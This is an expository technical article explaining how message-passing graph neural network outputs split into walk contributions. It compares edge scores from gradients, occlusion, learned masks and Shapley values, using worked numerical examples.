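# Decomposing graph neural network outputs into walk contributions, and what this reveals about edges

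## Message-passing networks, walks and edge scores

A graph neural network takes a graph as input, such as a molecule (atoms joined by bonds) or a set of scientific papers joined by citations. Most of these networks work by message passing. Every node holds a list of numbers, and each layer updates that list using the lists of the node's neighbours. After L layers, a node's numbers can depend on anything within L steps of it, through information that arrived by many different routes. A walk decomposition splits the network's output into one contribution per route. Adding up the contributions of all the routes that use an edge gives that edge a score. A chemist might use these scores to see which bonds led a network to predict that a molecule causes mutations.

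### One layer of message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Each node v has a feature vector x_v. In Cora, one of the datasets that Kipf and Welling (2016) used in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, the 2,708 nodes are papers, the 5,429 edges are citations, and a paper's features record which words occur in it. The task is to sort the papers into seven classes. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per node, with a 1 where an edge joins the two nodes and a 0 elsewhere.

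The general scheme owes its name to Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, who showed that at least eight earlier models fit one pattern. Each neighbour sends a message, the node adds the messages up, and an update function turns the sum and the node's old state into a new state. After the last layer a readout function produces the prediction, from a single node's vector or from all of them together. A narrower formula covers most of the networks that matter for walks:

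$$h_v^{(\ell)} = \varphi\Big(W^{(\ell)} \sum_{u} a_{vu}\, h_u^{(\ell-1)}\Big), \qquad h_v^{(0)} = x_v$$

The sum is the aggregate step. It runs over the neighbours of v and, in most designs, v itself (a "self-connection"). The number a_vu is the weight on the edge from u to v. The rest is the update step. All nodes share the matrix W, which is learned in training and mixes the coordinates of the vector. The activation function φ is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

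Three common types of network differ mainly in the weight a_vu.

- The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, takes a plain sum. Neighbours have weight 1 and the node itself has weight 1 + ε, where ε is fixed or learned. A small multi-layer network replaces the single matrix and activation. Xu and colleagues chose the sum because an average cannot distinguish a neighbourhood from one with the same mix of nodes in double the number.
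- Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) scales by degree. The weight is 1/√(d_v d_u), where d_v counts the edges at v including its self-connection, so a message between two busy nodes counts for less.
- The graph attention network (GAT), from Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, learns its weights. A small function scores each neighbour from the two nodes' current vectors, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one.

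A GCN's weights depend only on the graph, while a GAT's also depend on the features and differ from layer to layer. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) proved in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* that the original GAT's attention scores rank possible neighbours in the same order for every node. They removed this restriction by reordering the operations inside the scoring function, and some later experiments use their version.

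### From layers to walks

Take three nodes in a line, 1–2–3, each with a self-connection. Give every node a single feature, set every W to 1, leave out the activation function and use plain sums. After one layer node 1 holds x₁ + x₂, node 2 holds x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and node 3 holds x₂ + x₃. In the second layer node 2 adds these three numbers together and gets

$$z = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3.$$

The coefficients count routes through the computation graph, which is the network unrolled. It has one copy of each node per layer, with an arrow from each copy to the copies it feeds in the next layer. Because every arrow points to the next layer, the computation graph has no loops, even if the input graph does. Gui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) call these arrows "layer edges" in *FlowX*. For an input graph with |E| edges, an L-layer network has |E| × L layer edges.

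A path through the computation graph contains one node from each layer, and each node after the first is either a neighbour of the previous node or the same node again. Without the layer labels, this sequence of L + 1 nodes is a walk in the input graph, and it can visit a node more than once. In the example, seven walks end at node 2. The table lists the product of the edge weights along each walk, first for the plain sum and then for a GCN, where d₁ = d₃ = 2 and d₂ = 3.

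| Walk | Starts from | Plain sum | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 → 2 | x₁ | 1 | 0.204 |
| 1 → 2 → 2 | x₁ | 1 | 0.136 |
| 2 → 1 → 2 | x₂ | 1 | 0.167 |
| 2 → 2 → 2 | x₂ | 1 | 0.111 |
| 2 → 3 → 2 | x₂ | 1 | 0.167 |
| 3 → 2 → 2 | x₃ | 1 | 0.136 |
| 3 → 3 → 2 | x₃ | 1 | 0.204 |

The walk 2 → 1 → 2 leaves node 2 and returns over the same edge. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, highlight a walk of this shape when they unfold a two-layer GCN on three nodes. Such walks are common because every undirected edge carries messages both ways in every layer.

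The same object has several names in the literature. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) call it a walk in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, Gui and colleagues call it a message flow, and He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) call it a path in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*. Real nodes hold vectors, and a neuron-level walk specifies both the nodes the signal visits and the coordinate it uses at each one. In Xiong and colleagues' drawing, the middle layer has two coordinates per node, so each ordinary walk contains two neuron-level walks. The strongest neuron-level walk need not lie inside the strongest ordinary walk, because many weak neuron-level walks can add up to a strong ordinary one, as Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) point out in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*.

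The number of walks grows quickly with depth. On the three-node line, 7 walks end at node 2 after two layers, 17 after three, 41 after four and 99 after five. The number of layer edges grows only in proportion to depth, which is one practical reason to score edges.

### Why edges are hard to score

In an image classifier the pixels enter at the first layer and nowhere else. A graph enters a message-passing network at every layer, because it determines the wiring. Kipf and Welling's two-layer model makes this visible:

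$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big)$$

Here X is the matrix of node features, and Â is the adjacency matrix with self-connections and degree scaling. Â appears twice, in nested expressions, so the output contains products of its entries. Schnake and colleagues argue that a first-order analysis, which considers one edge at a time, therefore cannot identify interactions between edges.

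The small example shows the effect. Put a single weight w on the edge between nodes 1 and 2, in both directions and both layers, and leave everything else at 1. The output at node 2 becomes

$$z(w) = 2w\,x_1 + w^2 x_2 + 2x_2 + 2x_3.$$

The squared term comes from the walk 2 → 1 → 2, which crosses the edge twice. He, Rafiey and colleagues treat the two directions as separate edges, so a walk needs three layers to repeat an edge, as in 1 → 2 → 1 → 2. A walk can repeat a self-connection in two layers.

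An edge's influence also depends on the later steps in the walk. In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer GAT on a synthetic infection task and examined the edge from node 40 to node 27, the target node. In the last layer, the edge has weight 0.25 and feeds the output directly. Its weight in the first layer is much higher, at 0.9, but that message must then pass through node 27's self-connection, which has weight 0.25, so it arrives at a strength of only 0.225.

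Some edges are important only in combination with others. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, give the example of an edge that is important only when another path in the graph closes a cycle with it. Gui and colleagues illustrate a related point with a traffic jam at a junction v₂. Edge scores can mark the roads in from v₁ and v₅ and the roads out to v₃ and v₄ as important without showing whether the cars from v₁ are heading for v₃ or v₄, which a planner needs to know when deciding where to build an overpass. Walk scores keep that information, but nobody can check them by deleting walks one at a time, because removing a layer edge removes every walk that runs through it.

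### Three kinds of edge score

Φ(G) denotes the network's output on graph G. Each edge (i, j) has a weight ω_ij, which equals 1 in the actual graph and multiplies any weight the network itself assigns to the edge.

The **edge gradient** is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, taken at the actual graph:

$$\mathrm{Grad}(i,j) = \frac{\partial \Phi(G)}{\partial \omega_{ij}}\bigg|_{\omega=1}$$

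The gradient measures the effect of a very small change, and one backward pass through the network computes it for all edges. Its known weakness is that it gives no credit where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The function rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but its gradient at x = 2 is zero, so x gets no credit even though it is the only variable.

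**Occlusion** deletes the edge and records the drop in the output:

$$\mathrm{Occ}(i,j) = \Phi(G) - \Phi(G \setminus (i,j))$$

Occlusion requires running the network again for every edge. In a GCN, deleting an edge also lowers the degrees of its two nodes and, if the program recomputes those degrees, raises the weights on the nodes' remaining edges. Even in the three-node example, with all features equal to 1, the edge between nodes 1 and 2 has a gradient of 4 but an occlusion score of 3 because of the squared term.

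A **learned mask** scores all the edges together. GNNExplainer, the best-known method of this kind, multiplies each entry of the adjacency matrix by a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts those numbers by gradient descent until the masked graph still yields the original prediction y with as few edges as possible. In the form that He, Rafiey and colleagues describe as most common, it minimises

$$-\log P\big(y \mid A \odot \Omega,\, X\big) + \alpha \lVert \Omega \rVert_1 + \beta H(\Omega)$$

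where Ω is the mask and ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The α term penalises large masks. The entropy H is highest for entries near one half, so the β term pushes them towards 0 or 1. The final entries serve as the edge scores, and Ying and colleagues drop the low ones to obtain a small explanatory subgraph.

Gradients and masks both treat an edge as if it could be partly present, but an edge in an unweighted graph is either present or absent. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, warn that fractional mask values may introduce new meaning or noise into the graph and so affect the explanation. Occlusion removes whole edges, but it also runs the network on a different graph from the one whose prediction is being explained.

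All three definitions produce input-level scores, which give each edge one number across all layers. Each also has a layerwise version, which scores every layer edge separately. For a mask, this means learning one Ω per layer.

### Completeness and the two questions

Sundararajan and colleagues call a set of scores complete if it adds up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at a baseline input. For edges, the natural baseline is the graph with every edge and self-connection removed. At least with the formula above, a network without bias terms (constants added in each layer) outputs zero at this baseline, so complete scores add up to the output itself. The same requirement is called "conservation" in work on layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output back through the network one layer at a time. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear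 Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) require the scores in every layer to have the same total.

Completeness is a weak test, since dividing the output equally among all edges would pass it, but failing it is still informative. With all features equal to 1, the three-node network outputs 7, and its seven walk contributions add up to 7. Its edge gradients, including those for self-connections, add up to 14, because every walk has two steps and the walk's full contribution is counted once for each step.

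A walk decomposition raises two questions. The first is when the sum over walks accurately describes the output. In the example it does, by plain arithmetic, but that network has no activation function, biases or attention, and each of these can make the factors along a walk depend on the rest of the graph. The second is what the walks imply about which edges matter, given that each walk uses several edges and shares them with many other walks.

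## How a linear network's output splits into walk contributions

In a network without activation functions or biases, the walk contributions add up exactly to the output. Such a network only adds vectors and multiplies them by fixed numbers and matrices. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and then adding, so the contribution of each message that arrives at a node can be tracked separately through to the output.

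### Expanding the layers

Without φ, the layer formula becomes

$$h_v^{(\ell)} = W^{(\ell)} \sum_{u} a_{vu}\, h_u^{(\ell-1)}.$$

He, Rafiey and colleagues use plain sums, where every edge has a_vu = 1, but the derivation holds for any fixed weights. They also give the last matrix a single row, so the output at node v is one number, z_v. With several classes, the same derivation applies to each class score.

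For two layers, substituting the first layer into the second gives

$$z_v = W^{(2)} \sum_{j} a_{vj}\, W^{(1)} \sum_{i} a_{ji}\, x_i = \sum_{i,j} a_{vj}\, a_{ji}\; W^{(2)} W^{(1)} x_i .$$

Each pair (i, j) with non-zero weights is a walk i → j → v. A third layer adds one more node to the walk, one more edge weight and one more matrix. After L layers the output is

$$z_v = \sum_{(j_0,\dots,j_L),\; j_L = v} \Big(\prod_{\ell=1}^{L} a_{j_\ell j_{\ell-1}}\Big)\, W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)}\, x_{j_0}.$$

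Each term is a walk contribution, which is the starting node's features multiplied by every matrix and edge weight along the walk. Xiong and colleagues sum over all sequences of L + 1 nodes, whether or not edges connect them. This doesn't change the total, because a missing edge has weight zero and makes its whole term zero. Multiplying out the matrices entry by entry would split each term further into neuron-level walks.

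All nodes share the same matrices, so the product W^(L)⋯W^(1) is the same for every walk. In a linear network, walks therefore differ only in their edge weights and starting features. With plain sums, all walks from the same starting node contribute the same amount, so the output depends only on how many there are. The entry of the matrix power A^L for v and u is the number of L-step walks from u to v.

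He, Rafiey and colleagues write the same sum with derivatives. Since z_v is linear in the features and has no constant term, it equals the sum over starting nodes u of ∂z_v/∂x_u times x_u. The chain rule then expands each derivative over the set Π of walks from u to v:

$$\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial x_u} = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\partial h_{j_\ell}^{(\ell)}}{\partial h_{j_{\ell-1}}^{(\ell-1)}}, \qquad \frac{\partial h_{j}^{(\ell)}}{\partial h_{i}^{(\ell-1)}} = a_{ji}\, W^{(\ell)}.$$

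This expansion has finitely many terms because the computation graph has no loops. It also extends more easily to networks with activation functions, because the derivatives still exist at almost every input.

The rest of the derivation uses a small example with three nodes a, b and v, edges a → v, v → a, b → v and v → b, and no self-connections. The network has three layers, and all weights equal 1. Each node has a single feature, which is 3 at a and −1 at b. Four three-step walks end at v.

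| Walk | Edge in layer 1 | Edge in layer 2 | Edge in layer 3 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → v → a → v | a → v | v → a | a → v | 3 |
| a → v → b → v | a → v | v → b | b → v | 3 |
| b → v → a → v | b → v | v → a | a → v | −1 |
| b → v → b → v | b → v | v → b | b → v | −1 |

The contributions add up to 4. Running the network layer by layer gives the same answer. Node v holds 3 − 1 = 2 after the first layer, a and b each hold 2 after the second, and v holds 4 after the third. The input feature at v doesn't affect this result, because no three-step walk leads from v back to v.

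### Starting from the graph instead of the features

Schnake and colleagues derive the walks differently, by treating the output as a function of the matrix of edge weights, Λ. In a network of T layers, every term of the output contains exactly T edge weights, so doubling all the edge weights multiplies the output by 2^T. They apply a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point using its derivatives there. Their reference point is sΛ, the same graph with every edge weight multiplied by s, and they let s go to zero. Derivatives of order below T go to zero with s, and derivatives of order above T are zero everywhere, so only the terms of order T remain, and they sum to the output.

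Each remaining term belongs to a "bag" of T edges, an unordered collection that allows repeats. To get from bags to walks, Schnake and colleagues give every layer its own copy of Λ. The output is linear in each copy, so differentiating twice with respect to the same copy gives zero, and only terms with one edge from each layer remain. Terms whose edges, in layer order, do not form a connected walk are also zero.

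On the undirected line 1–2–3, with two layers and a readout that sums all the nodes' outputs, the bag containing edges 1–2 and 2–3 corresponds to two walks, 1 → 2 → 3 and 3 → 2 → 1. The bag's score is the sum of the two walks' scores, so it does not determine how much each walk contributed. Unlike the bag, a walk also shows whether a message crossed an edge early or late in the network.

### Earlier sums over paths

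Researchers used such sums to study training before anyone used them to explain graph networks. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, wrote the output of an ordinary fully connected ReLU network as

$$Y = q \sum_{i} \sum_{j} X_{i,j}\, A_{i,j} \prod_{k=1}^{H} w_{i,j}^{(k)}.$$

The index i runs over the inputs, and j runs over the paths from input i to the output. The w's are the weights along the path, q is a scaling constant, and A is 1 if the path is active and 0 if a ReLU blocks it. When every A is 1, the formula is a sum over neuron-level paths in a linear network. Choromanska and colleagues used the formula to study why training rarely gets stuck in bad solutions, by comparing the training loss to a physics model of disordered magnets. The comparison required assumptions they called "possibly unrealistic", including that all paths are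 equally likely to be active and that inputs on different paths are independent.

Kawaguchi (*Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, 2016) started from the same sum and justified it by noting that the network is a directed acyclic graph. He kept weaker versions of two of the seven assumptions and dropped the rest. With these assumptions, the network behaves like a linear one when its output is averaged over which paths are active. He proved that every local minimum of the averaged network's loss is a global minimum.

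*Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) brought this sum over walks to graph networks. To measure how strongly one node influences another, the paper takes the derivative of the second node's final vector with respect to the first node's input features. The proof expands this derivative into walks between nodes, then into paths through individual units. In a GCN that averages over neighbours, each step contributes a factor of one over the number of neighbours, counting the node itself. The product of these factors is the probability that a random walker starting at the output node follows the walk in reverse. If the network is linear, a node's influence on the output node is exactly proportional to the probability that the random walker ends at that node. The proof needs an assumption about active paths only for ReLU networks, where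 the result holds on average.

He, Rafiey and colleagues credit this proof for their technique. They multiply the derivative by the starting node's features, which turns a measure of influence into a share of the output. The multiplication matters because a node with strong influence still contributes nothing if its features are zero.

### Walks that stay put and walks that skip layers

Without self-connections, a message has to move at every layer. In the example, a message from a cannot move to v in one step and stay there. Adding a self-connection of weight 1 at every node allows this, and the number of walks from a to v rises from two to five. The three new walks, a → a → a → v, a → a → v → v and a → v → v → v, each use the edge a → v once and stay in place twice. The number of walks from b to v also rises to five, and seven walks now go from v back to v, so the output becomes 5 × 3 −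 5 × 1 + 7x_v = 10 + 7x_v.

A wait multiplies the message by the layer's matrix and the self-connection's weight, just as a move multiplies it by the layer's matrix and the edge's weight. In a linear version of GIN, the self-connection has weight 1 + ε, so a walk that waits k times carries a factor of (1 + ε)^k.

A skip connection, also called a residual connection, adds a node's old vector to its new one without applying the layer's matrix:

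$$h_v^{(\ell)} = h_v^{(\ell-1)} + W^{(\ell)} \sum_{u} a_{vu}\, h_u^{(\ell-1)}.$$

Expanding two such layers gives four kinds of term:

$$h_v^{(2)} = x_v + \sum_u a_{vu} W^{(1)} x_u + \sum_u a_{vu} W^{(2)} x_u + \sum_{j,u} a_{vj}\, a_{ju}\, W^{(2)} W^{(1)} x_u .$$

At each layer, the message either takes a step, which multiplies it by an edge weight and the layer's matrix, or skips the layer without either multiplication. Skips therefore create shorter walks. In the purely linear case, all walks pass through the same matrices, but with skips, two walks from the same node can pass through different ones. Schnake and colleagues compare the skip connection in SchNet, a network for predicting the properties of molecules, to a self-loop. The comparison works for tracing routes, but a self-loop, unlike a skip, applies the layer's matrix.

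*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) expands image classifiers in the same way. A network with n skippable blocks has 2^n paths, most of them of medium length. In a network with 54 blocks, more than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. Deleting one block removes half of the paths, yet this hardly changed the performance of a trained 54-block network, except for a modest drop when the deleted block was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution. Deleting any layer of a conventional 15-layer network, which has only one path at the level of layers, reduced its performance to chance.

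That experiment suggests that the paths are partly redundant, but it does not measure what each path contributes. The blocks in those networks are nonlinear. If y₀ is the input and f₁ and f₂ are blocks, f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) splits into f₂(y₀) + f₂(f₁(y₀)) when f₂ is linear, but generally not when f₂ is nonlinear.

Xu, Li and colleagues trained GCNs with residual connections on the Cora citation graph and drew heat maps of which nodes influenced a given node. The maps roughly matched those of a "lazy" random walker with an extra 0.4 probability of staying put at each step, a value they chose for the visual comparison. Their design, the jumping knowledge network, sends a node's vectors from every layer directly to the end of the network and combines them there. If the combination is linear, the output is a sum over walks of every length from zero to L. For a version that takes the largest value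 in each coordinate, they proved only that influence is, on average, a mixture of random walks of these lengths, again under an assumption about which paths are active.

### The contribution of one layer edge

Many walks pass through the same layer edge, and in a linear network their total has a simple form. To track it, give each layer edge from i to j in layer ℓ its own copy, ω_ij^(ℓ), of the edge weight ω_ij. Proposition 4.4 of He, Rafiey and colleagues defines the layerwise edge contribution as the derivative with respect to this weight:

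$$C^{(\ell)}(i,j) = \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial \omega_{ij}^{(\ell)}} = \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial h_j^{(\ell)}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_j^{(\ell)}}{\partial h_i^{(\ell-1)}} \cdot h_i^{(\ell-1)}.$$

It then states that, for a linear network, the contributions within any one layer add up to the output:

$$z_v = \sum_{(i,j)\, \in\, E^{(\ell)}} C^{(\ell)}(i,j),$$

where E^(ℓ) is the set of layer edges in layer ℓ.

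The proof begins by splitting every walk through the layer edge into the steps before the edge, the edge itself and the steps after it. The first part always ends at i and the last part always starts at j, so any first part can be combined with any last part. The sum over all combinations is therefore a product of two sums, one over the first parts and one over the last parts.

- The beginnings, applied to their starting features, add up to h_i^(ℓ−1). This is the walk formula again, for a network of ℓ − 1 layers with its output at i.
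- The edge multiplies what arrives by a_ji W^(ℓ), which is the middle factor in the definition.
- The endings add up to ∂z_v/∂h_j^(ℓ), the effect on the output of a change in j's vector at layer ℓ.

The product of the three factors is the total contribution of all the walks through the layer edge. In the last layer, nothing comes after the edge, so the final factor is 1.

The rest of the proof depends on one fact: every walk takes exactly one step in layer ℓ. Adding up the contributions of all the edges in that layer therefore counts every walk once, and the total is z_v. The same fact means that no term of the output contains two weights from the same layer, so the output is a weighted sum of the layer's contributions:

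$$z_v = \sum_{(i,j)\, \in\, E^{(\ell)}} \omega_{ij}^{(\ell)}\, C^{(\ell)}(i,j).$$

None of these contributions depends on a weight in layer ℓ. Changing ω_ij^(ℓ) from 1 to 0 deletes the layer edge and lowers the output by exactly C^(ℓ)(i, j). By Corollary 4.5, layerwise gradients and layerwise occlusion give identical scores for a linear network, so the gradients supply the occlusion scores without the extra runs.

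An input's gradient usually differs from its contribution. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments, x₁ and x₂, that grow to a total of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into the second investment. But if someone invests $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these contributions. For a layer edge, the input is the weight ω, which equals 1, so the gradient equals the contribution.

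Applied to the example, the formula gives these scores:

| Layer | Edge | What arrives | Routes onward to v | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a → v | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | b → v | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | v → a | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | v → b | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | a → v | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | b → v | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The scores in each layer add up to 4. The remaining layer edges, such as the copy of v → a in layer 1, score zero because no walk that uses them ends at v. The edge b → v scores −2 in layer 1, where it carries b's own negative feature, and 2 in layer 3, where it mostly passes on what came from a.

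### Deleting several edges in the same layer

Deleting several edges from one layer lowers the output by exactly the sum of their contributions, because the output is a weighted sum over that layer's edges. In the example, removing a → v from layer 1 changes the output from 4 to −2, a drop of 6. Also removing b → v, which contributes −2, brings the output to 0, a total drop of 4.

Ancona and colleagues call this property Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if the scores of any n inputs add up to the change in the output when those inputs are removed together. Occlusion satisfies the case n = 1 by definition, and completeness is the case where n is the total number of inputs. Ancona and colleagues proved that five common attribution methods, including occlusion and gradient times input, satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear, and that all five then give the same scores.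 A single score per input can't represent interactions between inputs.

They also tested how closely trained networks match this ideal. For various values of n, they removed 100 random sets of n inputs from each example and correlated the change in output with the sum of the removed inputs' scores. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, the correlation was nearly perfect for almost all n and the methods gave similar results, so each word contributed almost independently of its context. On the more complex networks, the methods gave different results.

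The output of a graph network with linear layers is a linear function of the edges in any single layer. He, Rafiey and colleagues note that layerwise contributions therefore satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n within a layer. The output is not a linear function of the graph as a whole, because weights from different layers multiply one another.

Deleting an edge from a layer lowers the output by that edge's contribution only if all the other weights stay the same. They don't if a GCN recomputes its degree scaling. In a two-layer GCN on the line 1–2–3, with self-connections and all features and matrices equal to 1, the second-layer edge from 1 to 2 contributes 0.371 to node 2's output of 1.125. Removing the edge between 1 and 2 from that layer and recomputing the degrees there lowers the output by only 0.096.

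The other condition concerns skip connections. A walk that skips layer ℓ uses none of that layer's ordinary edges, so the contributions of those edges no longer add up to the output. The sum equals the output again if we count each skip as an extra edge in the layer, with the identity in place of the matrix.

### Deleting edges in different layers

Additivity fails when the deletions involve more than one layer, because a single walk can pass through several of the deleted edges. Suppose we delete a → v from layers 1 and 3 of the example. Its contributions there are 6 and 2, so the output would drop by 8 if they were additive. But only the walk b → v → b → v remains, so the output falls from 4 to −1, a drop of 5. The difference of 3 is the contribution of a → v → a → v, which uses the edge in both layers and is therefore counted in both the 6 and the 2.

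Writing the output as a function of the two weights shows the overlap directly. With ω₁ for the copy of a → v in layer 1 and ω₃ for the copy in layer 3,

$$z_v = -1 + 3\omega_1 - \omega_3 + 3\omega_1\omega_3.$$

The product term belongs to the walk that uses both copies. It disappears when either weight becomes zero, so each single deletion includes its full value of 3, but deleting both copies can remove it only once. For any two layer edges e and f in different layers, the effect of deleting both is

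$$C(e) + C(f) - C(e,f),$$

where C(e, f) is the total contribution of the walks that use both. Deleting three or more edges from different layers requires further corrections of the same kind.

Some pairs are still additive. No walk uses both v → a in layer 2 and b → v in layer 3, so deleting both edges lowers the output by 2 + 2 = 4. But v → a in layer 2 and a → v in layer 3 lie on exactly the same walks, so deleting either or both lowers the output by 2. Deleting an edge from the input graph removes its copies from every layer, so the same overlaps affect any single score for that edge.

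## Turning walk contributions into one score per edge

Each edge in the input graph has a copy in every layer of the network, and a single walk can use several of these copies. A single score for the edge has to combine all of them. In a linear network with fixed edge weights, the walk contributions are exact, so if two methods give the same edge different scores, it is because they combine the walks differently.

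### Three ways to count a walk

Give each edge e of the input graph one weight ω_e, the same in every layer. Let c(π) be the contribution of walk π when all the weights equal 1, and let n_e(π) be the number of times the walk uses edge e. For other weights the output is

$$z(\omega) = \sum_{\pi} c(\pi) \prod_{e} \omega_e^{\,n_e(\pi)}.$$

In the example with nodes a, b and v, write p for the weight of a → v, q for b → v, r for v → a and s for v → b. The four walks become four terms:

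$$z = 3p^2r + 3pqs - pqr - q^2s = (3p - q)(pr + qs).$$

The first bracket is node v's value after one layer. The second counts the round trips from v through a and through b. When every weight is 1, the output is 2 × 2 = 4, as before.

Three rules turn these terms into edge scores.

- The edge gradient counts a walk once per use. Differentiating a term with respect to ω_e brings down the exponent n_e(π), so a walk that uses the edge twice counts double.
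- Occlusion counts a walk once if it uses the edge at all. Setting ω_e to zero removes the whole term, whether the exponent is 1 or 2.
- Equal shares divide the contribution by d(π), the number of distinct edges on the walk, and give each of those edges one part.

| Rule | Edge e receives | a → v | b → v | v → a | v → b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge gradient | n_e(π) · c(π) | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
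| Occlusion | c(π) | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Equal shares | c(π) / d(π) | 13/6 | 1/6 | 7/6 | 1/2 | 4 |

For instance, the walk a → v → a → v contributes 3. It adds 6 to the gradient of a → v, 3 to its occlusion score and 3/2 to its equal share.

The gradients add up to three times the output because every walk has three steps. Multiplying every edge weight by t multiplies the output by t^L, and differentiating both sides at t = 1 gives

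$$\sum_e \omega_e \frac{\partial z}{\partial \omega_e} = L\,z.$$

This is Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. It applies here only if the self-connections are counted as edges, as they were when the gradients on the line 1–2–3 added up to twice the output.

Occlusion scores have no such fixed total, and only the equal shares are complete. The sum of the occlusion scores counts each walk d(π) times, which here gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 3 − 3 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 10.

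The gradient of b → v is zero, but the edge still affects the output. Its copy in layer 1 contributes −2 and its copy in layer 3 contributes +2, and the input-level gradient is their sum. As a function of this edge's weight q alone, the output is 3 + 2q − q², which peaks at q = 1. A small change in the weight from 1 therefore barely changes the output, while deleting the edge (q = 0) lowers it from 4 to 3.

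The edges v → a and v → b tie under both the gradient and occlusion, since each lies on one walk worth 3 and one worth −1. Dividing each walk's value equally among its distinct edges separates them. The positive walk through v → a has two distinct edges and the negative one has three, so v → a scores 3/2 − 1/3 = 7/6. For v → b, the positive walk has three distinct edges and the negative one has two, so it scores 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The difference matters when keeping only two edges. Keeping a → v and v → a leaves an output of 3, while keeping a → v and v → b leaves zero, because those two edges do not complete any three-step walk to v.

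### Equal shares are Shapley values

Cooperative game theory studies how to divide a gain among players who produced it together. A game assigns a value F(S) to every coalition S, meaning every subset of the players. Lloyd Shapley's solution from 1953 pays each player its average marginal contribution. For m players it is

$$\phi_e = \sum_{S \subseteq E \setminus \{e\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[F(S \cup \{e\}) - F(S)\big].$$

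The weights correspond to players joining one at a time in random order, with each player receiving the change in value that its arrival causes. Only this division satisfies all four properties listed in *TopoSHAP* (Papillon and Miolane, 2026). The shares add up to the total gain (efficiency). Players that make the same difference to every coalition receive the same share (symmetry). A player that never makes a difference receives nothing. A player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each (linearity).

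Edges can be scored by treating them as the players in a game. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) defines F(S) in the edge-deletion game as the network's output on a graph with all the original nodes but only the edges in S.

In a linear network without biases, a walk survives when S contains all of its edges, and it then contributes the same amount as in the full graph. So

$$F(S) = \sum_{\pi:\, E(\pi) \subseteq S} c(\pi),$$

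where E(π) is the set of distinct edges on the walk. This is a sum of one small game per walk, in which a coalition earns c(π) if it has the complete walk and nothing otherwise. Edges that are not on the walk never make a difference, so they receive nothing. The d(π) edges on the walk are interchangeable, so they receive equal amounts, which must add up to c(π). Each gets c(π)/d(π), and linearity lets us add these payments over all the walks. The result is the equal-shares rule. Random arrival gives the same answer more directly, since the last of a walk's edges to arrive completes it, and each edge is equally likely to be last.

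The full calculation for b → v shows what the average contains.

| Edges already present | Output without b → v | Output with b → v | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| a → v | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| v → a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| v → b | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1/12 |
| a → v, v → a | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1/12 |
| a → v, v → b | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1/12 |
| v → a, v → b | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1/12 |
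| all three | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |

The weighted sum is 1/6. The edge raises the output in two of the eight situations and lowers it in three. Occlusion uses only the last row, where all the other edges are present.

### Shapley values depend on the choice of players

Four properties determine the division once the game is defined, but the game itself is a choice. Suppose each undirected edge is one player, so that a → v and v → a are kept or removed together. The gradients of the two directions add, giving 10 for the edge between a and v and 2 for the edge between b and v. The Shapley values become 4 and 0, whereas the values for the separate directions sum to 10/3 and 2/3. In the undirected game, a → v → a → v uses a single player, which receives all 3 units, and b → v → b → v gives its whole −1 to the other edge.

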